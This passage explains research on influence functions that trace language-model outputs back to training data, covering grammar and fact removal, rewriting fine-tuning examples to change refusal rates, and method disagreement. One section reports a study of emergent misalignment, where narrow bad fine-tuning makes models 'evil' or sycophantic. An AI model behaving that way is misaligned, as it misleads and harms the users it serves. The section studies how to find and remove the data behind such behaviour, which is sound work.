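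The removal mostly worked for grammar. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on negative polarity items fell from 86.0% to 54.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on wh-islands fell from 58.7% to 44.5%, but the full model had hardly learned this rule. Two models that were guessing would produce the required pattern, one right and the other wrong, on a quarter of the pairs, so some of the wh-island questions may have passed step 3 by luck. Filtering did not remove the ability to use "there", perhaps because the filter missed some sentences or because the construction is easy to learn.

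For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used statements that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They removed training sentences that named both entities, and those that named only one if it was fairly rare. On facts that the training text supported, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia, and from 18.8% to 15.1% for one trained on Common Corpus, a more general collection. Only 261 facts for the Wikipedia model and 52 for the Common Corpus model passed step 3. Filtering also corrected some answers. For example, without Warsaw in the training text, a model might choose Prague instead of Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

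To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared three influence methods (K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity) with BM25, which they applied to the same difference. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the removed property.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
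|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Wh-island effects | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was the weakest. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because "himself" and "herself" are the only words that differ between the two test sentences, and any sentence containing the right one is likely to have the property. It scored poorly on facts for a similar reason. If the two sentences differ only in "France" and "Germany", BM25 retrieves sentences about France whether or not they mention Paris. It did much better when the query was the whole correct sentence.

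An ordinary answer has no matching incorrect sentence, so there is no second influence score to subtract. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there", wh-islands and facts, but it was not enough for reflexives and negative polarity items.

Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it can help a model connect "boy" with "his" and so with "himself". Of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Others contained only the phrase for the relation, such as "capital of".

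Some of this is an artefact. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. But the 66% may also reflect how the model learned. Models can pick up a tendency to answer "Paris" from the many sentences that mention Paris, and most of the facts survived the removal of sentences that named both entities, so a list without the expected sentence isn't necessarily wrong.

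These results come from small GPT-2-type models, with one random seed for each amount of training text. The filters missed some sentences, and the influence methods searched a sample of about 5 million sentences.

### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues retrained models to test whether text without a construction, such as the sentence about the boy's knee, really helps a model learn it. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contained it directly and trained a new model without the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

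The query was a set of sentence pairs. The loss for a pair is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and $\sigma$ is as in the formula for logistic regression. As in logistic regression, examples have the most weight in the gradient when the model is unsure or wrong. A pair's weight falls from 0.5 when the model has no preference to 0.02 when $m$ is 4.

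Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new pairs more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena and for models started from five sets of random weights. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number chosen by BM25. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, it lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 of those examples.

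The effect was specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered performance by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did, but they typically had 4.7 times as much of the relevant structure in the phenomena where Dai and colleagues could measure it. One influential sentence for a rule about reflexives in relative clauses had a reflexive and a subject but no relative clause.

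This experiment is the best evidence that influence scores can find text that shapes a language model but that a keyword search would miss. It took 270 training runs, which is possible only with small models. It also measured the effect of groups of 60,000 sentences on a whole class of test pairs. Dai and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't show whether the scores predict the size of an effect. The largest losses occurred for rules that the models had learned poorly, where accuracy may depend on accidental features of the test sentences.

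### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

Results for larger models are less encouraging. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2024) in which large influence scores went with negligible changes in a language model's behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and colleagues among recent studies in which deleting or upweighting influential examples often worked little better than doing the same to random ones.

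Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the method had picked the wrong examples or whether changing their weight was a poor way to use them. They fine-tuned four open models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and studied how often each declined to answer questions with no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. For each model, they took the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples scored most helpful for this behaviour and the 2.5% scored most harmful. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote the responses, then trained again from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

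Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and larger or smaller weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses in the examples worked much better. Models declined to answer more often after the responses were changed to refusals, and less often after they were changed to answers. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

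This result shows that the ranking finds questions where a new response would have a large effect, but it doesn't show that the influence scores are accurate. An influence function predicts the effect of giving an unchanged example more or less weight, and that prediction failed. Rewriting a response changes the example's gradient, so the original score doesn't predict the effect of the rewrite, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. One helpful example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. It makes sense that teaching a model to answer such a question would change how it responds to other unanswerable ones, whether or not the original example had much effect on its present behaviour.

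Deletion failed here but worked in the grammar experiments, although both removed about 2.5% of the data. Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so those models learned only from the remaining text. The models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned had already been trained on a huge amount of text and may have learned from it when to decline. Influence scores for the fine-tuning examples can't account for what the models learned earlier.

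### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Kowal and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the query. An influence function normally measures a training example's effect on the loss for a particular string of words, so it tends to find text that resembles those words. Someone who asks why a model flatters its users wants to understand flattery in general, which a single flattering sentence represents poorly.

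Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the loss with a measure of the concept. It starts with a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that corresponds to the concept. Researchers can find such a direction by training a simple classifier on the activations or by using a feature from a sparse autoencoder. If $a(q)$ is the layer's activation for the query, the strength of the concept is the dot product $v\cdot a(q)$, and the influence of a training example on it is

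$$-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(q)\big)^T H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A positive value means that extra weight on $z$ strengthens the concept. The training example still enters through its ordinary loss.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in other areas. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, trained again, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained models were.

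Removing the top examples reduced the bad behaviour substantially with every method, and Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for the trait "evil" in the 7-billion-parameter model. Deletion worked better here than in the study by Luo and colleagues. The datasets may explain the difference, because half of the examples in each one caused the behaviour, while ordinary fine-tuning data contain few examples of any one kind.

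Much faster methods did nearly as well. The simplest multiplies $v$ by the activation for the training example and needs no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. However, it doesn't account for what the model would have written anyway. If the concept measures 5 in both the training response and the model's own response to the same prompt, the model has little to learn from the example, but the example still gets a score of 5. A second method uses the difference between the two measurements, which is 0 in this case. It took 142 seconds because the model has to write its own responses.

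Concept Influence is less closely tied to a single answer. It shows which training examples strengthened flattery when the model processed this query, but that explains the answer only if flattery was the reason for it. The user also has to suspect the concept beforehand and find a direction that represents it faithfully.

### Reading the list for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France and reads the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. If Sindlinger and colleagues' results for Wikipedia carried over, about two of the ten would name both Paris and France, and six or seven would name only one of them. It would be wrong to treat the top sentence as the source of the answer. Keyword search is better for finding a source, though a document that states the fact may have had no effect on the model.

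The choice of influence method also matters. Schoenegger and Roth found only moderate agreement between the full rankings of related methods. They also tested whether methods agree on which of two documents is more influential. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs and tried to predict one method's choice from another's scores. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family of methods. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for keyword methods and text embeddings.

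Even the higher figure may overstate how well the methods agree, because the test fits a separate rule for each query, and that rule may reverse the order. If two methods agree on 80% of the pairs for one query and 20% for another, the test reports 80% accuracy for both, although the rankings are nearly opposite for the second query. This could explain why plain gradient products and influence functions predicted each other's ordering of pairs well even though their rankings had almost no correlation on average. Users can't assume that two methods would put the same documents at the top of their lists.

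Influence scores for individual tokens show roughly which part of a long passage mattered, but they are hard to interpret more finely. A document's gradient is a sum with one term for each token, so Grosse and colleagues could divide the document's influence score among its tokens and colour the text accordingly. But each term also depends on the words before and after the token, and the strongest colour falls on the word before the one the model is learning to predict. If "George" is the important word in "President George Washington", the colour appears on "President". Grosse and colleagues learned little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative scores.

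A list of influential documents is most useful for suggesting hypotheses about the kind of text behind an answer. If the list for a mathematical answer contains worked methods and no copies of the answer, the model probably didn't just repeat one from memory, provided that the search covered enough of the training text. If every passage shares an odd phrase with the query, the model may be responding to the phrase. Changing the wording of the prompt tests either hypothesis in minutes. Testing whether the documents themselves made the difference requires retraining the model without them and others like them, which almost nobody can afford to do for one answer from a large model.
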